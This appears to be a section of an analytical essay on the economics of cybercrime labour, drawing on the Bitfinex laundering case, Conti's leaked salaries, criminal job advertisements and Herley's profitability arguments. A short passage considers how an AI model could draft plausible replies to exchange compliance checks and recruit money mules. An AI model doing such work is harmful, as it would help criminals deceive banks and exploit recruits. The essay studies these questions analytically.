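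The two frozen amounts in the affidavit come to $341,000, while the coins that left the wallet had been worth about $15 million even on the day of the theft. The affidavit therefore does not support the inference in DSHR's Blog (2022) that much of the moved bitcoin ended up in frozen accounts. It does not list every account, but when the couple refused to answer questions, they probably lost more in abandoned laundering opportunities than in coins.

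The accounts that worked were in the couple's own names or those of their companies. Three such accounts at one exchange received about $2.9 million in bitcoin between March 2017 and October 2021, and the couple sent nearly all of it to American bank accounts. When the exchange asked questions, they answered by email. Lichtenstein wrote that he had bought his first bitcoin in 2011, though he told a different exchange he had been investing since 2013. Morgan said her coins were gifts from him. These answers satisfied the exchange for years, but they tied the stolen money to two people with a known address in New York.

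Using real names did not solve the problem of scale either. In August 2018 Morgan complained that her personal account let her withdraw only $500 a day by one method or $15,000 a month by another. At $15,000 a month, withdrawing the original $71 million from one account would have taken almost 400 years. She later opened a business account, apparently to sell more bitcoin with less scrutiny.

Lichtenstein may also have left the coins unspent by choice, since their value rose more than fiftyfold while he held them and the couple may not have wanted to spend billions. But he was clearly still looking for ways to sell. His online storage held a folder of other people's identity documents, links to dark net sellers of passports, and notes on banks he might use. Choice and difficulty selling probably both played a part, and nobody can tell from this case how much he would have sold if accounts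 had been easy to get.

He also travelled to Ukraine and Kazakhstan to exchange cryptocurrency for cash, according to TRM Labs' *Ilya Lichtenstein sentenced for role in Bitfinex hack in Razzlekhan case* (2024). The couple turned some of the money into gold coins, which Morgan buried and investigators later dug up. Both pleaded guilty in August 2023, and in November 2024 a judge sentenced Lichtenstein to five years in prison.

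### Launderers who work for many clients

Lichtenstein did most of the work himself and put his own name at risk. North Korean hackers have instead relied on outside traders to exchange what they steal. The hackers lack a way to open accounts and collect ordinary money, which is especially hard for agents of a country under heavy financial sanctions. They are unlikely to need software from the traders, since people who can break into a cryptocurrency exchange can presumably move coins between addresses.

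A hacker who hires a trader has to hand over the coins before the money arrives, which is the same problem carders had with strangers. A trader who pays reliably is therefore valuable to many groups at once. In a 2014 threat assessment, Europol's *Crime Areas* already described specialist organisations that managed laundering for several criminal enterprises.

Such services can become very large. Butler reports that the founder of Liberty Reserve, a private digital currency whose customers did not depend on banks, pleaded guilty in 2016 to laundering more than $250 million. Like the encrypted phone companies, a service of that size is a single point of failure for all its customers.

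The number of brand names is a poor guide to the number of launderers. Two of the five mixers in van Wegberg's test seem to have had the same operator, and a trader can also work under several names or pass a client's coins to someone else. If many groups depend on a few traders, an arrest could slow crimes that appear unrelated, but it would change little if replacements were waiting, as with most booters. The best test would compare fees and payment delays before and after the loss of a large launderer. A lasting rise in both would suggest that trusted launderers were scarce, unless the remaining ones were charging more because their risk of arrest had risen.

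### Software, names and cash

Software skill was the least scarce of what these offenders needed. Two mixers sold it to anyone for 0.5 to 1.4 percent of the amount mixed, and Lichtenstein had plenty of it but still could not sell his coins freely. An AI model that writes programs could also have automated his transfers, but he already had the skill to do that himself.

Accounts in believable names were much scarcer, and a model could help with part of the work. The first exchange froze its seven accounts after nobody answered its questions. A model can write a consistent reply in the account holder's language within seconds. Lichtenstein gave two different dates for the same purchase, a mistake a model would be less likely to make. A model could also write job offers to money mules and correspond with hundreds of them. The recruiters Florêncio and Herley described had to persuade each person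 separately, so making persuasion easier might have eased the shortage of mules.

However, a good reply does not create a bank statement that the bank will confirm. Florêncio and Herley noted that opening an American bank account required government identification and a visit to a branch, usually with a camera. Where banks have replaced the visit with an online check, forged documents and images may be enough, so criminals have less need for a real person. Each account would still have a withdrawal limit and might be usable for only a few transfers. Using a model to double the number of willing mules would double the money that got through only if banks did not react, and they would probably tighten their checks if they saw twice as many suspicious transfers.

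A model can do least about the shortage of people who pay out cash. It could find traders, translate messages and compare fees. But the trader must have the cash, or access to someone who does, and be willing to hand it over after receiving the coins. Clients trust a trader to do this because of earlier deals, a shared acquaintance or their own ability to retaliate. A model could imitate a reliable trader's writing style, but that would help cheats at least as much as reliable traders, and might leave offenders more dependent on the few traders they already knew.

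## Criminal groups as employers: pay, recruitment and the supply of talent

Many of the people who write and maintain criminal software earn a monthly salary from a group that assigns their work, whereas the traders who exchange stolen cryptocurrency take a cut of every deal. For these salaried workers, the choice between crime and lawful work is largely a choice between two jobs, so a version of Becker's inequality that compares pay describes their decision well.

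### What a criminal employer has to pay

Suppose a criminal group offers a programmer w dollars a year. There is a chance q that the group will never pay, and a yearly chance p of an arrest that would cost the programmer L in fines, lost earnings and time in prison. The offer is worth taking if

(1 − q) × w − p × L > legal wage

so the lowest acceptable offer is (legal wage + p × L) ÷ (1 − q). The two programmers below are invented, and the figures only illustrate how the formula works.

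| | Well-paid programmer, active police | Poorly paid programmer, inactive police |
|---|---|---|
| Legal wage | $40,000 | $15,000 |
| Chance of no payment (q) | 20% | 20% |
| Yearly chance of arrest (p) | 3% | 0.2% |
| Cost of arrest (L) | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Expected yearly cost of arrest (p × L) | $15,000 | $1,000 |
| Lowest acceptable offer | $68,750 | $20,000 |

Of the $48,750 difference between the two offers, $31,250 comes from the legal wage and $17,500 from the risk of arrest. The risk of not being paid raises what both programmers demand by a quarter, so a group known for paying on time can hire for less than one that cheats its staff.

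A group that expects an extra programmer to bring in $50,000 a year can afford to hire one in a country where programmers are poorly paid, but not in a richer country where they earn more than that. In the richer country, the group would seem to face a shortage of programmers, even though plenty of people there have the skill. It can get around this by hiring abroad over the internet, provided the programmer speaks the group's language.

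The formula assumes that the criminal job replaces the legal one, but often it doesn't. *Lawless Cyberspace* (Rodeheffer, 2025) reports that hacking supplements the income of thousands of people in Russian-speaking countries, while a smaller number live on it entirely. Someone who hacks in the evenings gives up free time instead of a salary. If the well-paid programmer valued those evenings at $5,000 a year, the lowest acceptable offer would drop from $68,750 to $25,000. A good legal job therefore deters people less from part-time crime than from leaving to commit crime full-time.

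### Programmers after the Soviet collapse

The end of the Soviet Union in 1991 caused legal work for technical specialists to collapse, so the region is a good place to test the labour explanation. The Soviet state had put great effort into technical education, with competitions and training camps for gifted young mathematicians. Rodeheffer writes that in the 1990s many technical specialists spent long periods with little or no work while inflation pushed them into poverty. Kshetri (2013), in *Cybercrimes in the Former Soviet Union and Central and Eastern Europe*, adds that a financial crash in 1998 put many programmers out of work, and that poor English limited their access to Western jobs. CarderPlanet opened in Odesa, Ukraine, three years after the crash.

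The risk of punishment at home was tiny. Kshetri cites five or six cybercrime prosecutions a year in Russia, and an estimate that 10,000 to 20,000 people there worked in bank fraud, spam and similar trades. These figures imply a yearly chance of prosecution of roughly 0.03 to 0.06 percent, well below the 0.2 percent in the example. In Ukraine, police arrested 400 people for internet and banking fraud between 2002 and 2011, and courts convicted eight. These numbers are crude and leave out foreign courts, such as the one in the United States that sentenced CarderPlanet's founder, Roman Vega, to 18 years.

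But much else changed in the same years, which makes the effect of unemployment hard to isolate. Some of the new states had no adequate laws against computer crime until the 2000s. Setting up a company and opening a bank account became quick and easy, which helped criminals cash out. The internet was only just reaching the region. Unemployment alone also can't explain the timing, since the Soviet economy collapsed about ten years before CarderPlanet opened.

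Legal work later improved, which allows a second test in the opposite direction. Foreign companies began sending programming work to the region in the 2000s, and by 2022 the IT sector made up 3.5 percent of Ukraine's economy. IT salaries in Ukraine and Belarus were often several times the average in other sectors. If poor pay had been the main cause of cybercrime, cybercrime should have declined. Instead, according to Rodeheffer, ransomware overtook carding and botnets as the most profitable business of the region's cybercriminals. This is consistent with the hiring formula, because ransomware also raised what groups could afford to pay, but it gives the formula little support, because a fall in crime would have been consistent with it too.

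At least one criminal company had no trouble hiring. Innovative Marketing Ukraine, based in Kyiv, sold fake antivirus software from 2003 to 2009. A researcher at the security company McAfee estimated that it had more than 600 employees in Ukraine and abroad. Kshetri reports that most were college students, and that some later worked for banks, consulting companies and genuine antivirus companies. One former employee, by then working at a bank, said that the salary had been good and that 20-year-olds don't think much about ethics. Staff like these seem to have faced almost no consequences if they were found out.

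Kshetri also repeats reports that organised crime groups paid top graduates up to ten times a legal wage. That figure is a maximum, and later evidence on pay shows nothing close to it for ordinary staff. If it were typical, it would suggest that very few graduates were both good enough and willing, because it is far more than the formula requires.

### Comparing countries

*A Crime 2.0* (Cho, 2016) looked for a link between technical skill and cybercrime in 2010 data from up to 28 European countries. Cho measured skill as the share of people who had ever created a website, and cybercrime as the share who had suffered one of six problems in the past year, such as a computer virus or card fraud. Cho also used an index of the rule of law, which runs from about −2.5 to 2.5 and covers property rights, contracts, police and courts.

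Skill alone had no clear relationship with cybercrime. When Cho allowed the relationship to vary with the rule of law, more skill went with more cybercrime where the rule of law was weak. This relationship weakened as the rule of law improved and disappeared at a rule-of-law score of about 2, roughly Finland's level. An increase in skill therefore went with a larger increase in cybercrime in Italy, which scored 0.38, than in the Netherlands, which scored 1.81.

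Cho's explanation is that talented people use their skills in legal business when the law protects their earnings from it. In the hiring formula, better institutions raise both the legal wage and the chance of arrest, so we can't tell from the result which of the two matters. The closest measure of a lack of legal work was unemployment among graduates aged 25 to 34, which had no significant effect in the main analysis. Cho notes that this figure covers all graduates and that unemployment among engineers would be more relevant.

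A more serious weakness is that the data count victims in each country, and the criminals may be elsewhere. A virus on a computer in Athens may come from Kyiv, in which case Greek skills and Greek law can't explain it. Cho argues that criminals hire locally because fraud requires local languages and knowledge, which is plausible for phishing but not for viruses. Creating a website also takes far less skill than writing malware. Finally, with 28 countries at most, a few unusual ones could produce the whole pattern.

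For *Mapping the global geography of cybercrime with the World Cybercrime Index* (2024), Bruce, Lusthaus and colleagues surveyed 92 cybercrime investigators and intelligence specialists between March and October 2021 to try to locate offenders. Each expert named up to five countries as the main sources of each of five kinds of cybercrime, and rated the offenders in each country from 1 to 10 for impact, professionalism and technical skill. A country's score for each kind of crime is its average rating multiplied by the share of experts who named it, scaled to run from 0 to 100. The table shows the overall score and three of the five kinds for selected countries.

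| Country | Overall | Technical products and services | Scams | Cash-out and laundering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 58.4 | 82.2 | 21.7 | 41.6 |
| Ukraine | 36.4 | 53.0 | 11.2 | 31.3 |
| China | 27.9 | 40.2 | 15.8 | 24.1 |
| United States | 25.0 | 27.6 | 22.7 | 26.6 |
| Nigeria | 21.3 | 7.9 | 52.2 | 14.9 |
| Romania | 14.8 | 17.8 | 13.2 | 11.5 |
| United Kingdom | 9.0 | 5.0 | 7.9 | 21.6 |
| India | 6.1 | 4.5 | 12.8 | 3.0 |

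Russia and Ukraine lead in technical crime, as the post-Soviet account predicts. But low pay for programmers can't explain the whole table. The United States pays programmers very well and comes fourth. India trains a huge number of programmers and pays them far less than the United States does, yet it scores under 5 for technical crime. Its large legal software industry may have absorbed people who would otherwise have been tempted by crime, which would support the labour explanation. India may equally have lacked the forums and criminal contacts that Russian speakers had.

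The index records experts' opinions, so it partly measures reputation. An investigator who has heard for 20 years that the best hackers are Russian may name Russia for that reason. Most of the experts came from Europe or North America, and only three came from South America. *Exploring the global geography of cybercrime and its driving forces* uses technical data and gets a different result, with most of the internet addresses linked to cybercrime in high-income regions. Bruce and colleagues argue that such data show the location of the equipment offenders use, not where the offenders live. I find this convincing, since botnets consist of other people's computers. Bruce and colleagues leave the causes of the pattern in their own index, such as education and corruption, to later research.

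### What job advertisements offered

Criminals' own attempts to hire are more direct evidence. CIO's *Cybercriminals face hacker talent shortage* (2016) reported on research by Digital Shadows, the security company that also described the trouble at Ripper.cc. Criminals were supposedly short of qualified malware writers, exploit developers and botnet operators, and also of money mules, who need hardly any skill. Part of the problem was secrecy, because advertising widely enough to attract applicants also makes a group easier for police to find. That would make any kind of worker harder to recruit, skilled or not. The article gives no count of unfilled jobs.

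The Russian security company Kaspersky has counted dark web job advertisements in two studies. *Come to the dark side*, published on its research site Securelist, describes about 200,000 job-related posts on 155 forums from January 2020 to June 2022. Its analysis of IT jobs uses 867 of those posts, and its pay figures come from little more than 160. *Dark web attracts laid-off workers, teenagers, and elite talent* (2025) covers another 2,225 posts, from January 2023 to June 2025.

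| Job | Median monthly pay, 2020–2022 | Average monthly pay, 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineer (takes programs apart to see how they work) | $4,000 | Over $5,000 |
| Attacker or penetration tester | $2,500 | $4,000 |
| Developer | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Analyst | $1,750 | Not given |
| IT administrator | $1,500 | Not given |
| Tester | $1,500 | Not given |
| Designer | $1,300 | Not given |

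Developers accounted for 61 percent of the IT posts in the earlier period. According to Kaspersky's *Developers, attackers and designers topped the list* (2023), 60 percent of the developer posts concerned web developers, who build things like phishing pages. More than a third of the IT posts therefore concerned a skill that many people have.

Applicants also seem to have become more plentiful. People looking for work wrote 17 percent of the job-related posts in the earlier period and 55 percent in the later one, although the two samples differ greatly in size and may not be comparable. Kaspersky's *What does the dark web job market look like in 2025* (2025) dates the rise in applicants to the end of 2023. The company attributes the surplus to layoffs and an influx of young people. Further layoffs of programmers, whether or not AI caused them, would presumably add to it. The new applicants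 may not have been the people groups needed. Their median age was 24, and 69 percent named no preferred field.

Security companies have a commercial interest in such findings. Both of Kaspersky's press releases recommend its own dark web monitoring service, and Lusthaus notes a wider concern that the industry exaggerates the threat because this is good for business. Reports of a talent shortage or of many teenage recruits make good headlines. The findings of modest salaries are somewhat easier to believe because they are less likely to frighten customers.

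### Inside Conti

The chat logs of the ransomware group Conti are better evidence than any advertisement, because the people who wrote them did not expect outsiders to read them. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files, and the attacker demands payment for the key. In February 2022, after Conti declared its support for the Russian government during the invasion of Ukraine, a Ukrainian researcher leaked its internal messages. Gray, Cable and colleagues (2023), in *Money Over Morals*, analysed 168,624 of them, from 463 user names. In one, a manager called Mango gave the group's leader, Stern, a list of staff and monthly salaries:

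| Team | People | Monthly salaries | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main team | 52 | $97,447 | $1,874 |
| Reverse engineering | 16 | $23,347 | $1,459 |
| Research | 6 | $12,500 | $2,083 |
| Intelligence from public sources | 4 | $9,000 | $2,250 |
| New team (one person yet to start) | 3 | $4,000 | $1,333 |
| Total | 81 | $146,294 | $1,806 |

Mango managed only part of the organisation, and its size changed quickly. Krebs on Security (2022) reports that Mango counted 62 employees on 18 July 2021 and 87 on 30 July. Two months earlier, Stern had asked for 100 more programmers. Several times, though, the group dismissed many people at once after a security breach.

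Most Conti employees earned $1,000 to $2,000 a month, and the work was dull. Staff who checked that antivirus software did not recognise the group's malware had to repeat the test about every four hours. Employees complained of working for days without sleep, and many left. The group therefore had to recruit constantly, much like the booters that kept losing their server managers.

Conti looked for recruits on ordinary job sites as well as criminal forums. According to another article in the same Krebs on Security series (2022), its personnel department budgeted thousands of dollars a month for job-site subscriptions. Recruiters bought software that gave them unauthorised access to the résumés on a Russian site, headhunter.ru, and then emailed programmers directly (Check Point Research, *Leaks of Conti Ransomware Group*, 2022). They complained about the number of unsuitable candidates. Employees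 who brought in a coder received a bonus if the newcomer stayed for more than a month. Conti's recruiters also approached hackers who had publicly posted their contact details in reply to an advertisement by REvil, a rival group.

Some recruits did not know that they were working for criminals. One manager told an applicant that the company made software for penetration testers, whom organisations hire to find weaknesses in their systems. A programmer called Zulas, who probably wrote the control system for the Trickbot malware, did not know what his program did. A colleague told him that it analysed advertisements. Stern said that programmers who worked out the truth were offered a raise, and that most then stayed. Others may have preferred not to ask. Gray and colleagues found employees wondering why they were paid in cryptocurrency and why they did not know their employer's name.

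A programmer who suspects nothing sees no risk of arrest, so p × L does not affect the decision. In the earlier example, this would cut the well-paid programmer's lowest acceptable offer by $18,750, but the poorly paid one's by only $1,250. Deception therefore saves little money in a country where police rarely pursue hackers. It probably helps mainly by reaching people who would refuse criminal work on principle, an objection the formula leaves out. A group that can deceive its staff can recruit from everyone with the right skills, so the number of willing offenders matters much less.

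Staff who learn the truth may not be free to leave. TechRepublic's *How IT jobs and recruiting on the dark web might trick you* reports that managers at FIN7, another criminal group, threatened employees who wanted to quit.

### Scarce skill or ordinary wages

Kaspersky found no significant difference between median pay for IT work on the dark web and in legal jobs. One post it collected was a genuine offer from a Russian bank for a remote developer at 125,000 roubles a month, about $1,670 before tax at the exchange rate Kaspersky used, plus a yearly bonus of 10 percent. The median criminal offer to a developer was $2,000 a month, a fifth more than the bank's salary. Under the hiring formula, if one criminal employer in five fails to pay, criminal employers must offer a quarter more than the legal wage, even without any risk of arrest. On this comparison with a single bank, the typical developer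 received no premium for scarce skill.

Reverse engineers seem to be an exception, since advertisements offered them a median of $4,000, twice as much as developers. The two jobs carry similar risks, so the gap probably reflects skill. But Conti paid its 16 reverse engineers about a fifth less than its average employee. The advertised median may be based on only a few advertisements, since there were only about 160 advertised salaries across seven jobs. Conti may also have given the title to people with less experience than the advertisements required.

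A few of Conti's programmers earned much more. Mango mentioned coders who made $5,000 to $10,000 a month. Gray and colleagues traced about $400,000 to a member called Baget, whom American and British sanctions list as a developer, and $1.2 million to a manager called Tramp. These totals are incomplete, and they cover payment addresses that the members seem to have claimed as their own. Baget's pay may reflect a rare skill, but a group that fears informers also has good reason to overpay someone who has proved loyal and knows its secrets.

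Conti could have paid its ordinary staff more. The blockchain-analysis company Chainalysis estimated Conti's ransom income in 2021 at $180 million. Conti split ransoms with affiliates, partners who broke into victims' networks. In the split payments that Gray and colleagues traced, Conti most often kept 20 percent. At that rate, its share would have been $36 million, about 20 times the yearly cost of the salaries on Mango's list. Conti's total spending was higher than those salaries, but estimates vary widely. Threatpost reports about $6 million in 13 months for pay, bonuses, tools and services, while Gray and colleagues found $21.9 million at addresses they labelled as salary, in chats covering about 20 months. The larger figure includes what managers took.

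Conti's managers did not behave like employers who believed that programmers were their scarcest resource. If a lack of programmers had been limiting the number of attacks, doubling the salaries on Mango's list would have cost under $2 million a year and probably paid for itself. Conti instead fined coders who underperformed, and advertised jobs at $2,000 a month although forum users mocked it for recruiting "galley slaves". Low pay also hurt the group in August 2021, when a disgruntled affiliate published its training materials. ThreatDown's *Ransomware turncoat leaks Conti data, lifts the lid on the ransomware business* quotes the leaker complaining about $1,500 in pay. But the managers may simply have been bad at their jobs. They also lost control of infected computers because nobody had paid the bill for a web address.

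The division of ransoms indicates that people who could break into a large company and take over its network had much more bargaining power than people who could write the software. A security researcher quoted in *The Workaday Life of the World's Most Dangerous Ransomware Gang* observed that many coders received a salary and no share of the ransom. Affiliates, who carried out the break-ins, commonly kept 80 percent, though part of that covered their expenses and risks.

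Even so, ransomware groups did not always have to pay to attract affiliates. *Inside LockBit* (2025), a study of data leaked from another large group, describes a low-tier affiliate programme that LockBit priced at $777 and used to scout for recruits. A group that can charge newcomers has plenty of applicants, though LockBit presumably ran the programme because it could not tell in advance which applicants were skilled.

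## Was technical skill ever the limit?

Conti paid most of its programmers ordinary wages, while the affiliates who broke into companies commonly kept four-fifths of the ransom. Perhaps criminals were never short of technical skill, and only seemed to be because so many people describe cybercrime as cleverer than it is. Collier and Clayton argue this at length.

In April 2020, a 17-year-old schoolboy in Lincolnshire, England, set up a website that imitated Love2shop, a seller of gift vouchers, and bought Google advertisements that put his site above the real one. He took it down after a week, having made £6,000. Police later found 12,000 card numbers on his computer and 197 PayPal accounts that had received £323,000 in total. He had put £200,000 of this into cryptocurrency, which was worth over £2 million by his trial in October 2021. Although the police called it a "sophisticated cyber fraud"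 and the judge agreed, imitating a website is easy, shops buy Google advertisements every day, and the boy had not encrypted his records.

In October 2015, teenagers stole customer details from TalkTalk, a British internet provider. They used SQL injection, in which a badly built website passes an attacker's commands on to its database. The technique had been known since before they were born. TalkTalk called the criminals "very smart" and said their attacks were becoming more sophisticated, but the regulator fined the company a record £400,000 for neglecting the most basic security measures.

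### Who gains from the word "sophisticated"

Many people benefit when a cyberattack seems sophisticated. Attackers win the admiration of their peers. A company that has lost its customers' data looks less negligent if nobody could have stopped the attack, and its IT department can use the same claim to ask for a bigger budget. Victims are more likely to get an investigation if the crime sounds serious. Police can excuse a failure to catch anyone, or take more credit for an arrest. Security companies sell products against advanced attacks, and their researchers build careers on talks about unusual ones. Collier and Clayton don't accuse all these people of lying, since many have seen too little cybercrime to know how ordinary its methods are.

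These incentives make reports of sophistication unreliable, but they don't prove that the attacks were simple. The schoolboy and the TalkTalk teenagers may also be unrepresentative, because police identified them, and careless people are easier to identify than skilled ones. Collier and Clayton's paper gives some broader evidence. The British government estimated in 2011 that at least 80 percent of successful attacks exploited weaknesses that simple good practice would have avoided. Few of the young people whom British police try to steer into security careers have the skills for those jobs. The paper's examples of real sophistication, such as the Stuxnet malware that disrupted Iran's nuclear programme, come from state-backed groups and a spyware company.

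Court decisions may not be a neutral measure of how sophisticated fraud has become. Since 1998, American sentencing rules have provided for longer sentences in frauds that involve "sophisticated means". Collier and Clayton report that the share of frauds where courts applied this provision rose from 2.9 percent in 2005 to 11.7 percent in 2013. Baer's *Unsophisticated Sentencing* (2015) considers whether fraudsters became more sophisticated, prosecutors pursued more sophisticated frauds, or courts gradually applied the term to more conduct, which Baer calls "sentencing creep". Collier and Clayton favour the last explanation, arguing that courts went on treating methods as complicated after technology had made them easy.

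But the cases had also changed. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing and Guideline Application Information for §2B1.1 Offenders* (2013) puts the median loss in these cases at $25,258 in 2005 and $95,408 in 2012, a nearly fourfold increase that is about the same as the increase in frauds judged sophisticated. Larger frauds probably take more planning, so a change in which frauds reached court could explain much of the trend without any creep.

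The label was a poor measure of a defendant's own skill in any case, because courts had applied it when the scheme as a whole was sophisticated, without asking what the defendant had done. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendment 792* stopped this in November 2015. Semisch (2019), in *What Does Federal Economic Crime Really Look Like?*, reports that 14.8 percent of offenders still received the increase in 2017. Excluding those who received it for moving a scheme to evade the authorities or running it from abroad, the rate was 10.5 percent. Only about a third of the 61 people in the computer fraud category received it, but the category is small and many online frauds probably fell under other headings, such as identity theft.

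### Few inventors, many small businesses

Collier and Clayton divide the people in and around cybercrime into six groups:

- Researchers discover new kinds of attack. There are very few of them, and most work for universities, security companies or governments.
- Skilled intruders break into particular organisations. They include criminals, state-backed groups and lawful penetration testers, and almost all of them rely on methods that somebody else discovered.
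- Tool builders and infrastructure providers package known methods and keep servers running. They rarely write code from scratch, and phishing kits have barely changed in 15 years.
- Entrepreneurs use these tools to make money, and they cause most of the serious direct harm.
- Beginners and petty fraudsters can just about use a service or follow a guide.
- Hacktivists attack for political or other non-financial reasons, and their skill varies widely.

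On this account, most of the people who do the damage run small businesses. They need to market a scheme, manage customers and find a way to make money from it, and a group may include only one or two technical people. Tool builders also compete largely on presentation, by holding flash sales, adding skull symbols to their programs and advertising trivial changes as new attacks. *Inside Crypter-as-a-Service* (2026), which studies sellers of software that hides malware from antivirus programs, likewise concludes that a technically poor product can succeed if buyers trust the seller and the price is right.

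### Attacks that would lose money

An attack can be technically easy and still never happen. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Florêncio and Herley try to explain why most internet users come to no harm in a given year, despite many insecure habits. They argue that an attack on large numbers of people has to be profitable on average. Knowing the name of a customer's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out a million dogs' names would cost far more than the information is worth. At ten minutes per name, finding them all would take one person about 80 years of full-time work.

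Herley sets out the argument more fully in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*. For a crime to continue, it must satisfy

E(G) > C

where E(G) is the average gain per attack, counting the failures, and C is the average cost, including the cost of finding victims and cashing out. Sending a fake bank email to twice as many people adds very little to the cost. Researching twice as many victims individually doubles it. An attacker who does such research must therefore choose people worth much more than the average, and Herley argues in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* that this works only if their value is easy to see and concentrated in a few people.

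Profitable victims are hard to pick out when they are rare. Let d be the share of people who are worth attacking, and T the share of attacks that must succeed for the attacker to break even. By Bayes' theorem, the attacker needs some visible clue, such as an occupation or address, that is about T/d times as common among profitable victims as among everyone else. If one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and one attack in 20 must succeed, then

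T/d = 0.05 ÷ 0.0001 = 500

Few clues are that informative. Herley gives the example of mammograms, where a positive result is about 14.5 times as likely for a woman with cancer as for a woman without it. An attacker with equally informative clues would find one profitable victim in about 690 attempts, and being better at breaking into accounts would not improve that rate.

This argument does not completely rule out the labour explanation, because C includes the cost of skilled work. Suppose an attack takes $50 of a specialist's time per victim and brings in $20 on average. Nobody will carry it out for money. If the same work cost $10, the attack would be profitable. But cheaper skill makes no difference where the gain is tiny or where most of the cost lies elsewhere, such as in recruiting money mules.

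### One author can be enough

Hughes and colleagues write that in the 1980s and early 1990s, a tiny, fairly skilled population committed a small number of very harmful crimes. The tools that later went on sale were at first so hard to use that a second business developed to help customers run them. By 2022, Collier and Clayton write, beginners were routinely using botnets and laundering money through cryptocurrency, which would have taken considerable technical knowledge ten or twenty years earlier. These beginners may have needed little skill because the few people who wrote the tools had already supplied it.

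Skill can therefore be rare among offenders and still determine when a crime spreads. If 10,000 people want to run a botnet but only ten can write the software, there will be at most ten botnets until one of the ten starts selling a kit. Soon after that, there could be thousands. Lack of skill had kept nearly all of the new operators out until the kit went on sale. But a researcher who interviews them afterward will find that almost none can write malware, and may wrongly conclude that skill hardly matters.

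Collier and Clayton accept much of this. They call the skill barrier "nonlinear" because one person who gets over it can usually lower it for others. They also point out that, in the few studies available, losing the people who maintained a criminal service caused substantial disruption. They therefore disagree with the labour explanation mainly about what the typical offender is like, and much less about what makes a crime spread.

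If one author is enough, however, it is hard to see why a shortage would last for years. Suppose n people are able to write a tool, and each has a probability s of deciding to sell it in any given year. The chance that at least one of them does so that year is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

With s at 1 percent and n at 100, this chance is 63 percent and the average wait is about a year and a half. With only ten capable people, the chance falls to just under 10 percent and the average wait exceeds ten years. The figures are invented, and real authors influence one another. Still, a shortage of authors can explain a long delay only if very few people have the skill or those who do are extremely reluctant to sell. The calculation does not cover ongoing work, such as updating an exploit kit.

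A supplier may also be hard to replace because of their contacts, even if another programmer could copy their software. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), a study of fraud on the dark net forum Dread, cites network research in which a fairly small number of well-connected people spread information between criminal communities.

### Evidence that would separate the two views

The two views differ most clearly about offenders who already had the skill. If skill was the limit, they should have been making money from the crime while others tried it and failed. If the crime did not pay, or needed something else that was missing, skilled offenders should have stayed away or got stuck too. Lichtenstein, the Bitfinex thief, fits this second view because he could automate his transfers but still had trouble selling the coins. The Blackhole exploit kit fits the first view. Its author had customers, and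 nobody fully replaced the product for months after his arrest.

Old forum posts could be better evidence than individual cases. For each year before a tool went on sale, researchers could count how many people asked for one, how many offered to pay, and whether anyone accepted. Many unanswered offers at good prices would support the labour explanation. If hardly anyone asked, the product probably created its own demand, as booters seem to have done among online gamers.

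Source code leaks are another test, because they make a program free without making it easy to use. If a crime grows right after a leak, the program's price was probably holding it back. If it grows only after someone offers the leaked program as a finished service, a lack of skill is the likelier reason. After the Zeus leak, some customers paid a monthly fee to have the free program set up for them, so they, at least, still needed someone else's skill.

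### The four technologies compared

The table applies these considerations and the four signs of a labour shortage to the technologies in the earlier sections. The dates are approximate. "First criminal use" means the earliest clearly recorded use, so the actual first use may have been earlier.

| Technology | Publicly available | First criminal use | Routine use | What ended the delay | Best sign of a labour shortage | Labour's share (confidence) |
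|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | 1991 | By 1995 | About 2015 for dark net drug sellers, 2016 or later for most offenders | Messaging apps that encrypt by default | Traffickers paid for ready-made phones | Partial (low) |
| Card fraud | Mid-1990s, with online card payment | 1990s, mostly by people working alone | Soon after 2000 | Forums where strangers could find partners, and more online shopping | Ripper.cc had trouble recruiting programmers | Minor (medium) |
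| Botnets | No single date, since early operators built their own | By the mid-2000s | About 2010 | Kits, followed by hired installation and booters | Active exploit kits fell by 87% after one arrest | Main (medium) |
| Cryptocurrency laundering | 2009 | By 2011 | By 2018 for ransoms, not yet by 2022 for criminal money in general | For ransoms, probably easier ways for victims to buy bitcoin | Skilled hackers relied on outside traders | Partial if trusted launderers count as specialists, otherwise minor (low) |

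No technology shows all four signs that technical skill was the limit. Botnets come closest, because Zeus became common within about three years of going on sale and Blackhole's customers had trouble replacing its author. The quick return of booters after police raids doesn't count against this, since the source code of many booters had leaked by then. Conti's modest salaries don't count against it either, because they date from 2021 and are weak evidence of how scarce malware authors were in 2005. The main doubt is that botnets might have spread just as fast without kits, because more people were banking online.

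A lack of skill must have stopped some offenders from using encryption, but the evidence does not distinguish them from the many who did not care whether anyone could read their messages. Interviews with offenders who tried PGP and gave up would do more to settle the question than further wiretap counts.

A shortage of skilled people explains less about card fraud than about the other cases, because carders mainly lacked partners they could trust. Willing specialists already existed before a forum made them easier to find, although the earlier isolation could be called a labour shortage.

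Whether a lack of skill limited criminals' use of cryptocurrency depends on what counts as a skill. Knowing how to satisfy an exchange's questions is a skill, but a professional launderer's clients also pay for the launderer's cash, accounts and record of honest dealing. Collier and Clayton remark that beginners routinely launder through cryptocurrency, while Europol found that criminal use of it remained small compared with cash. These can both be true, since beginners probably have only small sums to launder.

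### Crimes that left no record

The table includes only technologies that criminals eventually used widely, which makes the comparison less reliable. In a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Zanero (2007) discussed predictions about worms, programs that spread by themselves from one computer to the next. Analysts had pointed to the Code Red worm of 2001 and the even faster SQL Slammer, and predicted faster and more destructive threats. Researchers had also described "Warhol worms" and "flash worms", designed to infect vulnerable computers across the internet within minutes or seconds. Zanero called their papers extremely good but said the worms had never appeared. Collier and Clayton give a similar example, Rowhammer, a method of corrupting a computer's memory that attackers have not used widely.

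A lack of skilled people could explain why criminals never built such worms, but so could a lack of profit. An attack that reaches millions of computers alerts every defender at once and, as Herley notes, attracts competitors. There were no offenders whose pay, customers or arrests could help decide between these explanations.

A history that leaves out crimes that never spread can overstate or understate how often a shortage of skill was the limit. Suppose 12 new crimes become technically possible. A shortage of specialists holds back four of them, and each spreads once somebody sells the tool. Nobody commits the other eight because they would lose money. A historian who studies only the crimes that spread will find a shortage behind every one, although it held back only a third of the 12. Now suppose the other eight would have paid well, but nobody with the skill ever agreed to sell it.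 The historian sees the same four crimes and misses the eight that the shortage prevented.

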